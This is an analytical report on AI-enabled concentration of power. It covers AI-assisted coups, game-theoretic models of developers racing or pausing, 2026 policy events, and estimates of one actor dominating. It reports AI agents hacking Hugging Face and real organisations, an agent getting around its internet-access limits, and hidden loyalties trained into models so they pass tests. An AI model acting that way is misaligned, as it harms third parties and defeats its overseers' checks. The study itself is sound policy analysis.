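A small group could also take the advantage from the rest of its own government or company. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups. People who seize power have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some may refuse. AI that could do the work of those soldiers and officials would remove that check.

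A head of state might, for example, replace soldiers with robots that obey him personally instead of the law. The report also warns that someone could secretly train a loyalty into AI systems, which would behave normally in tests and later help that person take over. If those systems then built their successors, they might pass the loyalty on. A few executives or officials might also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else had weaker AI.

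A plot is easier to hide when it needs fewer people. Suppose each person involved has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 100 people would have a 0.6% chance of staying secret, compared with 77% for one that needs five. Real conspirators choose people they trust and can frighten them into silence, so these figures only illustrate how much the number of people matters.

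Davidson and his colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, whoever gives the order. Outside experts would test the systems for hidden loyalties, and developers would protect the training process from tampering by their own senior staff. Several institutions would have access to the best models, so that no small group had exclusive use of them. Military AI would have to obey the law, and no single official would command too much of it.

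These safeguards can conflict with other aims. Giving more institutions access to a model makes it harder for one group to misuse, but also gives thieves more places to steal it from. Someone also has to decide which orders are lawful. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's requests limited what the military could do to citizens, but it also let a private company overrule officials who answer to an elected president.

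The plotters would also risk losing power to their own AI. If they had replaced most of their soldiers and officials with it, few people would be left to stop it.

### Persuasion as a route to power

AI might also win power by changing people's minds. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

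Persuading someone to donate is much easier than persuading an army to change sides. Changing someone's political opinions also seems harder than getting them to donate. In an experiment run before the 2024 American election and published in *Nature* in December 2025, conversations with an AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

Effects of that size could still decide a close election. Suppose an AI talks to a fifth of voters and persuades one in 50 of them to switch from one party to the other. That is 0.4% of all votes, enough to move the margin between the two parties by 0.8 percentage points. But the other party could use AI too, and many voters would not agree to talk to an AI. The winner would still face courts, a legislature and the next election.

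Persuading a few powerful people might achieve more than persuading millions of voters. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* suggests that "superpersuasion" could let a very small group gain a decisive strategic advantage. The experiments do not test this, because their participants were not generals or ministers, who have advisers and secret information.

### What governments did in autumn 2026

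On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a one-page accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists what it asks of each company:

- internal controls on dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking;
- an internal team to check those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
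- an independent board committee to oversee the work.

The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and nothing in it stops one developer from pulling far ahead. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although their companies are among the five that own most of the world's AI computing power.

President Trump also told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so the term's use in official titles does not mean that officials think machines have surpassed people. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Under its charter, the force will reportedly consider whether developers should have to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump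 launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the plan lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

Clayton said in an interview that he wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" (covered in MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). He argued for better reporting by citing Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Mandatory reports of such incidents would help officials notice dangerous behaviour. But a company could report every incident without disclosing how fast its research was accelerating, which a government would need to know to spot a growing lead.

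The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks should help both sides share ways of testing advanced models and warn each other directly of serious incidents. He said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this promise. Even if both sides keep it, they can still race for an AI lead, because the promise only limits how they use that lead in war.

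### One joint Western project?

The United States and its allies could combine their leading developers into one project. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI together had computing power equal to roughly six million H100 chips, about three times as much as all of China. A merger would also end the race between Western companies, so they could delay a dangerous model without being overtaken by one another. Several governments could supervise the project and pay for one very strong security programme.

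But a joint Western project would also remove the competitors that now keep any one developer from controlling the best AI. Anyone who took over the project, by a coup or by ordinary political means, would face no Western rival. A spy could steal everything by breaking into one organisation. China might respond by speeding up its own work or sabotaging the project. In 2024, researchers now at Forethought tentatively argued against a single Western project, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

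Allies would also have reason to hesitate before joining an AI project on American soil, because they could be shut out once it succeeded. Britain helped build the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut it off from American nuclear secrets. To prevent this, allies might insist on keeping copies of the models in their own data centres, though each copy would be another target for thieves.

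*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a broader version, in which all the nuclear-armed states move their most advanced AI work into one complex and inspect each other for secret projects. Including China and Russia would remove the main outside rivals but would require far more trust. The essay gives attempts at a multipolar outcome a three-in-four chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, compared with one in four for attempts at a unipolar one. Both figures are personal guesses, and the higher one covers several kinds of multipolar outcome, not just a joint project.

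### What middle powers could gain

The June order cut off Anthropic's customers in allied countries along with everyone else. A group of middle powers with its own models and data centres could have kept using AI, even if those models were months behind. It could run open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off, instead of training its own from scratch.

The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about as much as the United States at market exchange rates, but they have much less AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that only about 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China, and American companies own some of that. If middle powers could pool half of that 18%, they would have nearly as much computing power as China.

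They could also use the parts of the chip supply chain that they control as leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. If these countries stopped exports together, the United States would struggle to expand its supply of advanced chips. But its existing chips would keep working, so an embargo would do little to stop a takeoff that lasted three months. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML gets the light sources for its most advanced machines from a subsidiary in California.

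Chatham House expects AI power to become more widely spread if current trends continue. Governments are spending more on military AI and want to depend less on foreign suppliers. If investors lost confidence in the biggest American projects, attention might shift to cheaper open models and to putting AI to use, where smaller countries are better placed. But Segal thinks middle powers may never catch the leaders if training stays expensive and AI begins to improve itself. Pooling resources therefore looks most useful in a slow takeoff, which would give coalition members time to build data centres and agree on who may use them.

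Getting countries to agree could be the hardest part of forming a coalition. A country that can buy American chips or host an American data centre may prefer its own deal with Washington to a share in a weaker common project, as the United Arab Emirates already seems to.

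## Would a leader spend its lead on safety or on dominance?

A developer that is ahead can use its lead to test its systems and fix problems, or it can keep advancing and widen the gap. The best-known model of this choice predicts that a leader takes more care the further ahead it is. Developers' behavior in 2026 fits that prediction poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training even though public measurements put them less than a month apart. The known triggers for the pauses were security incidents.

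### What a delay costs

Suppose a leader thinks it is four months ahead and wants to spend three of them on safety work. If capability doubles every month and the rival keeps its pace, the leader goes from being 16 times as capable as the rival to twice as capable. If capability doubles every six months, the ratio falls only from 1.6 to 1.1. The leader gives up more power by the same delay in a fast takeoff, although better AI might get more safety research done in three months.

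The leader also can't be sure where its rival is. Suppose its estimate of four months has an error that follows a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance the rival is already ahead | Chance the rival is ahead after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | under 0.1% | 16% |
| 2 months | 2% | 31% |
| 3 months | 9% | 37% |

Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it reduces the risk and how bad the leader thinks a rival's victory would be. Suppose either developer has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it hurries, and three months of safety work would cut the leader's chance to 10%. With two months of uncertainty, a leader that considers a rival's success no better than a disaster should hurry, because hurrying gives it a 68% chance of a good outcome and delaying gives it 62%. A leader that thinks a rival's success would be half as good as its own should delay.

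With only one month of uncertainty, even the leader that dreads a rival's success should delay, because delaying raises its chance of a good outcome from 70% to 76%. A leader that is four months ahead is more likely to be careful if it knows the size of its lead.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

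A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is the teams' enmity. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The effect of a lead is easiest to derive when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is Δ ahead of the second team and chooses safety s. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it a score of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore holds back as long as

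s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader sets its safety level, s, to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), or takes full precautions if Δ is at least as large as e. If it took any more care, the second team would skimp on safety and overtake it. A leader that is 0.3 ahead takes 30% of full precautions when enmity is 1, and 60% when enmity is 0.5.

The next table shows the chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. Here μ is 1, which means that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in skill.

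| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

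More surprisingly, the teams are safest on average when they know nothing. With two teams and an enmity of 1, ignorant teams both choose a safety level of 0.5. Informed teams adjust to the actual gap, so a leader chooses more safety than that if it is 0.6 ahead and less if it is 0.2 ahead. Gaps below 0.5 occur three quarters of the time, so information makes the teams less safe on average. It helped the leader in the earlier example because that leader had a long lead.

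In this simplified model, teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to what others do. They all feel the same enmity, agree on the risk, and lose the same amount of speed for each precaution. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and no team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits and suggest adding uncertain estimates, unequal enmity and choices made over time.

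### Rivals that can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that respond to each other by choosing, at every moment, how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's.

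The outcome depends on the effective risk λ, the constant rate of disaster at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the changing risk.

| Effective risk | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Firms race |
| λ between the two limits | Firms may race or keep pace with safety research |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Firms can keep pace with safety research, and racing whatever happens is no longer stable |

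In one of their examples, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both kept pace with safety research. But a leader that slows down while its rival races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too, and that small loss is enough to stop it from slowing down alone.

This model gives less support to the idea that leaders with longer leads are safer. The leader pauses only if safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise it would give up too much by waiting, so it races forever, even though the danger is greatest then. A longer lead also makes the leader less willing to stop and let the follower catch up. Unlike the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, which cares only about finishing first, this leader earns more for as long as it stays ahead, so it has more to lose by waiting.

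The two models also differ on secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is moderate, firms can keep a slow pace only if they learn of each other's progress soon enough. A firm that hides its best AI models for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Anthropic's unreleased internal models create this kind of delay, which would make a mutual slowdown harder to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds each firm's suspicion that the other may never stop, whatever happens. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also gives each firm less to lose by waiting for the other to stop first. These results fit what two chief executives said at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic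 agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### Anthropic's conditional promise

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

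According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now lists the precautions it thinks the whole industry should take, and commits to following them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are too. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it is still free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

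Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. A LessWrong commenter was more critical, calling the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

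GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's argument that the old promise gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive precautions or a pause. A condition based on the size of the lead has a similar flaw, since a company that wants to keep going has a reason to think its lead is small. Anthropic could easily say this because OpenAI is so close behind, and OpenAI could make the same argument about Anthropic.

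### What stopped training in 2026

OpenAI's first pause, the two-week halt to reinforcement learning, followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

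Accounts of what caused OpenAI's broader September pause differ. Press Trust of India traced it to the agent that got around limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot on September 20. The Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than eight weeks after announcing the pause, so at least some of the restricted work must have resumed by then.

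These pauses probably set OpenAI back less than their length suggests, since it could shift computing power to other models, though the pauses may have delayed its best ones. There is little sign that rivals slowed down in response. Anthropic kept finishing new models. Meta delayed a model that autumn, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay to Meta's own safety and security concerns.

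Amodei asked for much more time in September, "an extra year or two" for safety research to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for such a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front. They have a point, because a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would let the leader spend more time on safety without losing first place.

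No developer had a large enough lead to pause for a year or two and stay ahead. Even a joint American pause of that length would have given Chinese developers time to overtake, unless they also slowed down or tighter controls held them back.

Events since October don't look like a slowdown. OpenAI has released its new model, Anthropic has said it may soon reach its threshold for doubled AI progress, and the White House accord sets no limit on speed.

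### Does a longer lead make a leader safer?

A leader with a very short lead has little time for caution, so the usual claim that close races leave none at all is partly right. But the pauses of 2026 are evidence against it. OpenAI stopped important work when its closest rival was weeks away, because the danger had become too visible to ignore. Both companies were reacting to incidents, though, and a company may be much less willing to stop for a danger that has not yet caused one.

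A longer lead gives more time for caution, but the leader still has to want to use it that way. If it underestimates the risk, it may see no reason to wait. In the earlier example, with one month of uncertainty, the true risks were 30% without a delay and 10% with one. If the leader thinks they are 6% and 2%, it will hurry unless it hardly cares who wins. Several developers are unlikely to all misjudge the risk in the same way, and the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to press ahead.

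Competition isn't the only reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates competitive pressure from impatience and from the risk a developer imposes on others. A developer with no close rival would still want its profits early, and other people would still bear much of the risk.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. American scientists had joined largely because they feared a German bomb. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, was almost the only scientist who left for that reason. The United States was still at war with Japan, so the government had another use for the bomb. An AI leader might likewise find new reasons to continue once its original reason no longer applied, especially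 if dominance seemed only months away.

A long lead can also make followers more dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Companies and states may behave differently from people playing a game for small stakes. But if they respond the same way, a leader that spends its whole lead on safety could be overtaken by a rival that has become more reckless.

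### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner. They grant that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, then examine the effects of the race itself.

Their strongest argument is that much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and those tests are of little use to a developer that will continue whatever the results. Racing also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of AI, and to use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it. If racing doubles the speed of development, they have half as long. Laws and treaties can't speed up to match, and well-behaved AI would not by itself prevent misuse or a preventive war.

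A common reply is that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical research, but point out that work on political agreements depends much less on advanced models.

They then question how much the winner would gain. A one-generation lead may not be decisive, and rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. A very rapid intelligence explosion might produce a bigger gap, but it would also raise the chance that nobody controlled the result.

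They summarise the argument in a series of payoffs for a state choosing whether to race.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

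In the first three rows, racing is never worse than holding back, whatever the rival does. Only the last row makes restraint pay. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

5p > 3p + (1 − p),

or when p is more than a third. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but the ranking shows that the case rests on cooperation being both possible and valuable. The dangers of racing are not enough by themselves.

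Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to join in. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race, but they note that human extinction might be far worse than a rival's dominance. A state that believed this, and thought a second racer would add much to the danger, could prefer to hold back even if its rival raced.

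By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which competition drives firms to deploy AI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. A firm that deploys AI in a hurry may have only a small chance of controlling it, but in the model whoever comes second has no chance at all. The result depends heavily on that assumption, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. If followers can still catch up or defend themselves, coming second is less bad and firms have less reason to rush.

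Later papers also differ over whether states could cooperate. Roussel, Lauwaert, Dung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues agree that racing would take time and resources away from safety research, but warn that regulation can restrain a race within one country more easily than between countries.

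Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on inspections and penalties to close that gap. In the *Strategic Preemption* model, inspections slow the race during development but destabilize its last stage, when one side may break away and finish alone. Making developers liable for harm, or sharing the winner's gains, would reduce the temptation to break away. A state could promise to share its gains, but its rivals would need a way to enforce that promise after it had won.

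## How probable is a single dominant actor at each takeoff speed?

Published estimates of the chance that one actor becomes dominant range from 17% to 64%, but they are answers to different questions. Only Kokotajlo's 2019 estimate assumes a particular takeoff speed, and he later withdrew a key argument behind it. A worked example with invented inputs gives about 7% for a fast takeoff and 2.5% for a slow one. With other defensible inputs, the fast-takeoff figure ranges from under 1% to about 40%, so the example is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for forecasting.

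### Published estimates

Four sources give a number for this probability. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) is a question on a public forecasting site. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Manifold's *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* is a market in which people bet play money. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay and *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* each give one author's guess.

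| Source | Date | Question | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2019 | Will a single project be able to gain a DSA, given a gradual takeoff? | One author | 30% or more |
| Metaculus | October 2024 | "Will transformative AI result in a singleton (as opposed to a multipolar world)?" | 54 forecasters | 50% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Same question | 59 forecasters | 33% |
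| Manifold | April 2025 | Will there be only one superintelligence for long enough that it becomes more powerful than any single government? | About 18 traders | 64% |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | 2025 or later | Will one nation gain a DSA and use it to control the future? | One author | 17% |

None of these figures comes from a survey of AI researchers or military specialists. The Metaculus forecast fell by 17 percentage points in 13 months, perhaps because developers' leads over one another stayed short. But with fewer than 60 forecasters, a handful of revised answers could also explain the drop. The 2024 forecast had a range of 17% to 74%, so the forecasters disagreed widely.

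Kokotajlo has not replaced his 30% estimate. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from around January 2021, restates his old argument as one for a "reasonable chance" of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), then explains the error in that argument without giving a new number. He told a reader that a DSA was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier periods of accelerating growth. He also says nobody gained a DSA during the Industrial Revolution, so one could be more likely in an AI takeoff and still be unlikely.

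Bostrom tied his 2014 judgement to takeoff speed but gave no percentages. He thought a takeoff of weeks or less would probably leave one project alone in front, a takeoff of many years might not, and a takeoff of months could go either way. Overall, he considered a singleton likely unless the projects collaborated extensively beforehand.

Davidson, writing for Forethought, also gives no probability for his conclusion that the leading AI country "likely could" outgrow the world if it tried hard to keep its technology from spreading. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the country would try this and someone who thinks there is a 90% chance could both agree with him.

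The most detailed takeoff forecasts are about dates. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, updates its timelines and takeoff forecasts about every quarter. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. An earlier date leaves less time to prepare, but it doesn't determine which developer gets there first or how far behind the others are.

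Scenarios don't establish how probable each outcome is. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most scenarios with short timelines lean towards a unipolar outcome, through either a government-backed project or an AI that escapes control. But writers may choose such stories because one winner is easier to describe than several rivals. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios, including corporate consolidation, geopolitical competition and a rapid takeoff, and declined to predict which would happen.

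### What the figures count

Differences in definition alone could produce most of the spread in estimates. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives the leading project a two-thirds chance of trying for a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance of trying for a multipolar one. It puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe at one in four for a unipolar attempt and three in four for a multipolar attempt, which makes the overall probabilities 17% for a unipolar outcome and 25% for a multipolar one. The other 58% is existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or loses control of its future.

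The author counts these catastrophes separately even if a single AI system ends up in charge. Leaving them out raises the unipolar share to 17 out of 42, or 40%. Counting them all as unipolar, on the assumption that each ends with one AI system in control, raises it to 75%. The same beliefs can therefore give a unipolar share of 17%, 40% or 75% depending on how catastrophes are treated, a wider range than the gap between Metaculus and Manifold.

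The questions also concern different holders of power, an AI system on Manifold and a nation in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*. Jacy Anthis, whose list of predictions inspired the Manifold market, explained that its question depends on whether the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before a second superintelligence exists. But such a system might still be weaker than several governments together, so it would not necessarily have a DSA.

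Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, usually after AI systems have taken over the company. Forecasters could credit that victory to a state, a company or an AI system. He also imagines AI systems launching a coup together, which could count as multipolar because there are many of them, or unipolar because they act as one coalition.

The time limits differ too. Metaculus plans to settle its question in 2050, while the definition in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* runs to at least the end of the century. A balance of power that collapsed in 2070 would count as multipolar only on Metaculus.

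"Fast" takeoff has no fixed definition. A six-month takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition but fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* also sets the limit at six months, but it covers only when such a takeoff will happen, not who will hold power afterwards.

The overall probability that one actor dominates is not enough to work out the probability at each takeoff speed. If a fast takeoff has a 30% chance and a slow one 70%, an overall probability of 33% could mean that one actor dominates after 33% of takeoffs at either speed, or after 96% of fast takeoffs and 6% of slow ones.

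### A worked example

The five links behind a unipolar outcome let us estimate its probability separately for each takeoff speed. In this example, a fast takeoff lasts three months and a slow one five years. Each input is an illustrative probability that one link holds, given that the earlier links have held.

| Link | Fast: input (range) | Result across the range | Slow: input (range) | Result across the range |
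|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead of at least two months exists | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) | 4.5–9.0% | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) | 1.7–3.4% |
| It becomes a large capability gap | 0.8 (0.5–0.9) | 4.2–7.6% | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 0.8–5.0% |
| The gap lasts long enough | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) | 4.0–10.8% | 0.4 (0.2–0.7) | 1.3–4.4% |
| The leader converts it into power | 0.4 (0.1–0.8) | 1.7–13.4% | 0.5 (0.2–0.8) | 1.0–4.0% |
| The leader uses that power, irreversibly | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) | 4.8–8.6% | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) | 1.8–3.2% |

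With the central inputs, the results are

fast: 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 6.7%

slow: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 2.5%

A large capability gap between the leader and its rivals is much more likely in a fast takeoff, because a two-month lead produces a larger gap when capability doubles faster. But the leader is slightly less likely to turn that gap into dominance then, because it has time for hacking but little time to build weapons or factories.

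Halving the probability of any link halves the final probability, so the result is most sensitive to the link whose high and low estimates differ by the largest factor. That link is conversion for a fast takeoff, with an eightfold range, and the capability gap for a slow one, with a sixfold range.

Two points in Wu (2022), *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, favour a low figure for conversion. Wu argues that rivals need only enough power to resist, which usually takes less time to acquire than enough to dominate. Wu also notes that a breakthrough can take years to become power, since scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 but the first bomb exploded only in 1945. The second point is weaker if AI speeds up engineering as much as it speeds up research.

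Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks a multipolar outcome is more likely, partly because extra intelligence may have diminishing returns and hardware takes time to build. If so, the capability gap would stay small even in a fairly fast takeoff. Alexander (2025), in *My takeaways from AI 2027*, by contrast, expects that in a takeoff lasting about a year, open-source models would fall too far behind to check the leader, and the first nation with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. His view implies high probabilities for the middle three links.

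If every link is set to the bottom of its range, the probability of a single dominant actor is 0.3% in a fast takeoff and 0.1% in a slow one. If every link is set to the top, the probabilities are 41% and 24%. These ranges overlap so much that someone optimistic about a leader's chances in a slow takeoff could give a higher figure than someone pessimistic about them in a fast one.

Kokotajlo's 30% is the probability that one actor would be able to dominate, so a fair comparison leaves out the last link. That raises the slow-takeoff estimate only to 3.6%. Even if a capability gap were certain, the estimate would not reach 30% with the other inputs unchanged, so he must have assigned higher probabilities to several links.

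Such optimism can be consistent, because errors in the links tend to go together. A larger capability gap, for example, also makes conversion easier. Suppose AI research in a slow takeoff is equally likely to keep bringing large gains or to stall early. If it keeps bringing gains, the chance of a large gap is 0.5 and the chance of conversion is 0.8. If it stalls, they are 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are 0.3 and 0.5, as in the table, and multiplying them gives 15%. The true chance of both is

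(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 2 = 21%.

Once the leader has a large gap, its chance of turning that gap into a decisive strategic advantage is therefore 70% rather than 50%, which raises the probability of a single dominant actor in a slow takeoff from 2.5% to 3.5%. Someone who estimates each step in isolation will get the lower figure even if every individual estimate is right.

The product is also a lower bound, since one actor could come to dominate without the first leader completing the chain. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses a similar method to ask whether competition will push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defence could prevent this. If competition is bound to prevail without them, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that all three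 are absent. Assadi deliberately recommends no particular probabilities.

### Outcomes between one ruler and many

Asking whether one actor would dominate or power would stay divided leaves out the possibility of two dominant powers. Suppose capability doubles every month, two developers are three weeks apart, and everyone else is six months behind. The leader would be 1.6 times as capable as its closest rival and 64 times as capable as the rest. If the top two were in different countries and could deter each other, the world would be multipolar, but most governments might have as little influence as under one ruler.

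Two such powers might eventually share control. In one scenario in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, rival nations hold each other back with threats of sabotage until they sign a treaty, enforced by AI systems that all sides can verify. The essay calls this multipolar, but an enforcement system that nobody could resist would come close to Bostrom's singleton. Assadi acknowledges that the boundary is unclear and gives the example of the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, when it is hard to tell whether the country was one state or many.

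A leader might also dominate only temporarily. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* treats a series of temporary hegemons as implausible, because a group with a DSA would use it to entrench itself. That seems likely for a leader that wants permanent control, but less so for one that expects to hand power back or faces elections. Even a long-lived world government need not be permanent. Assadi points out that a million years is only a tiny part of the time before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

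Economic dominance might be incomplete as well as temporary. Assadi argues that a coalition with 5% of world output could still have considerable leverage over one with 95% if the smaller coalition had nuclear weapons. A forecaster who measured dominance by output would call that world unipolar, even though the larger coalition might not be able to impose its will.

Even if power starts out divided, one actor could come to dominate later. If three successive leaders each had the 6.7% chance from the fast case, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one became dominant would be about 19%. The real figure could be lower if an early failure put rivals on their guard, or higher if military technology came to favour attackers. Forecasts for 2050 should therefore differ from forecasts for the end of the century, even among people who agree about the first takeoff.

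The winner may not be among today's competitors. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 asking whether one state would rule the whole Middle East and North Africa. The obvious candidates were the Byzantine and Persian empires. Within about 50 years, Arab armies united by a new religion had conquered Persia and taken Syria and Egypt from the Byzantines.
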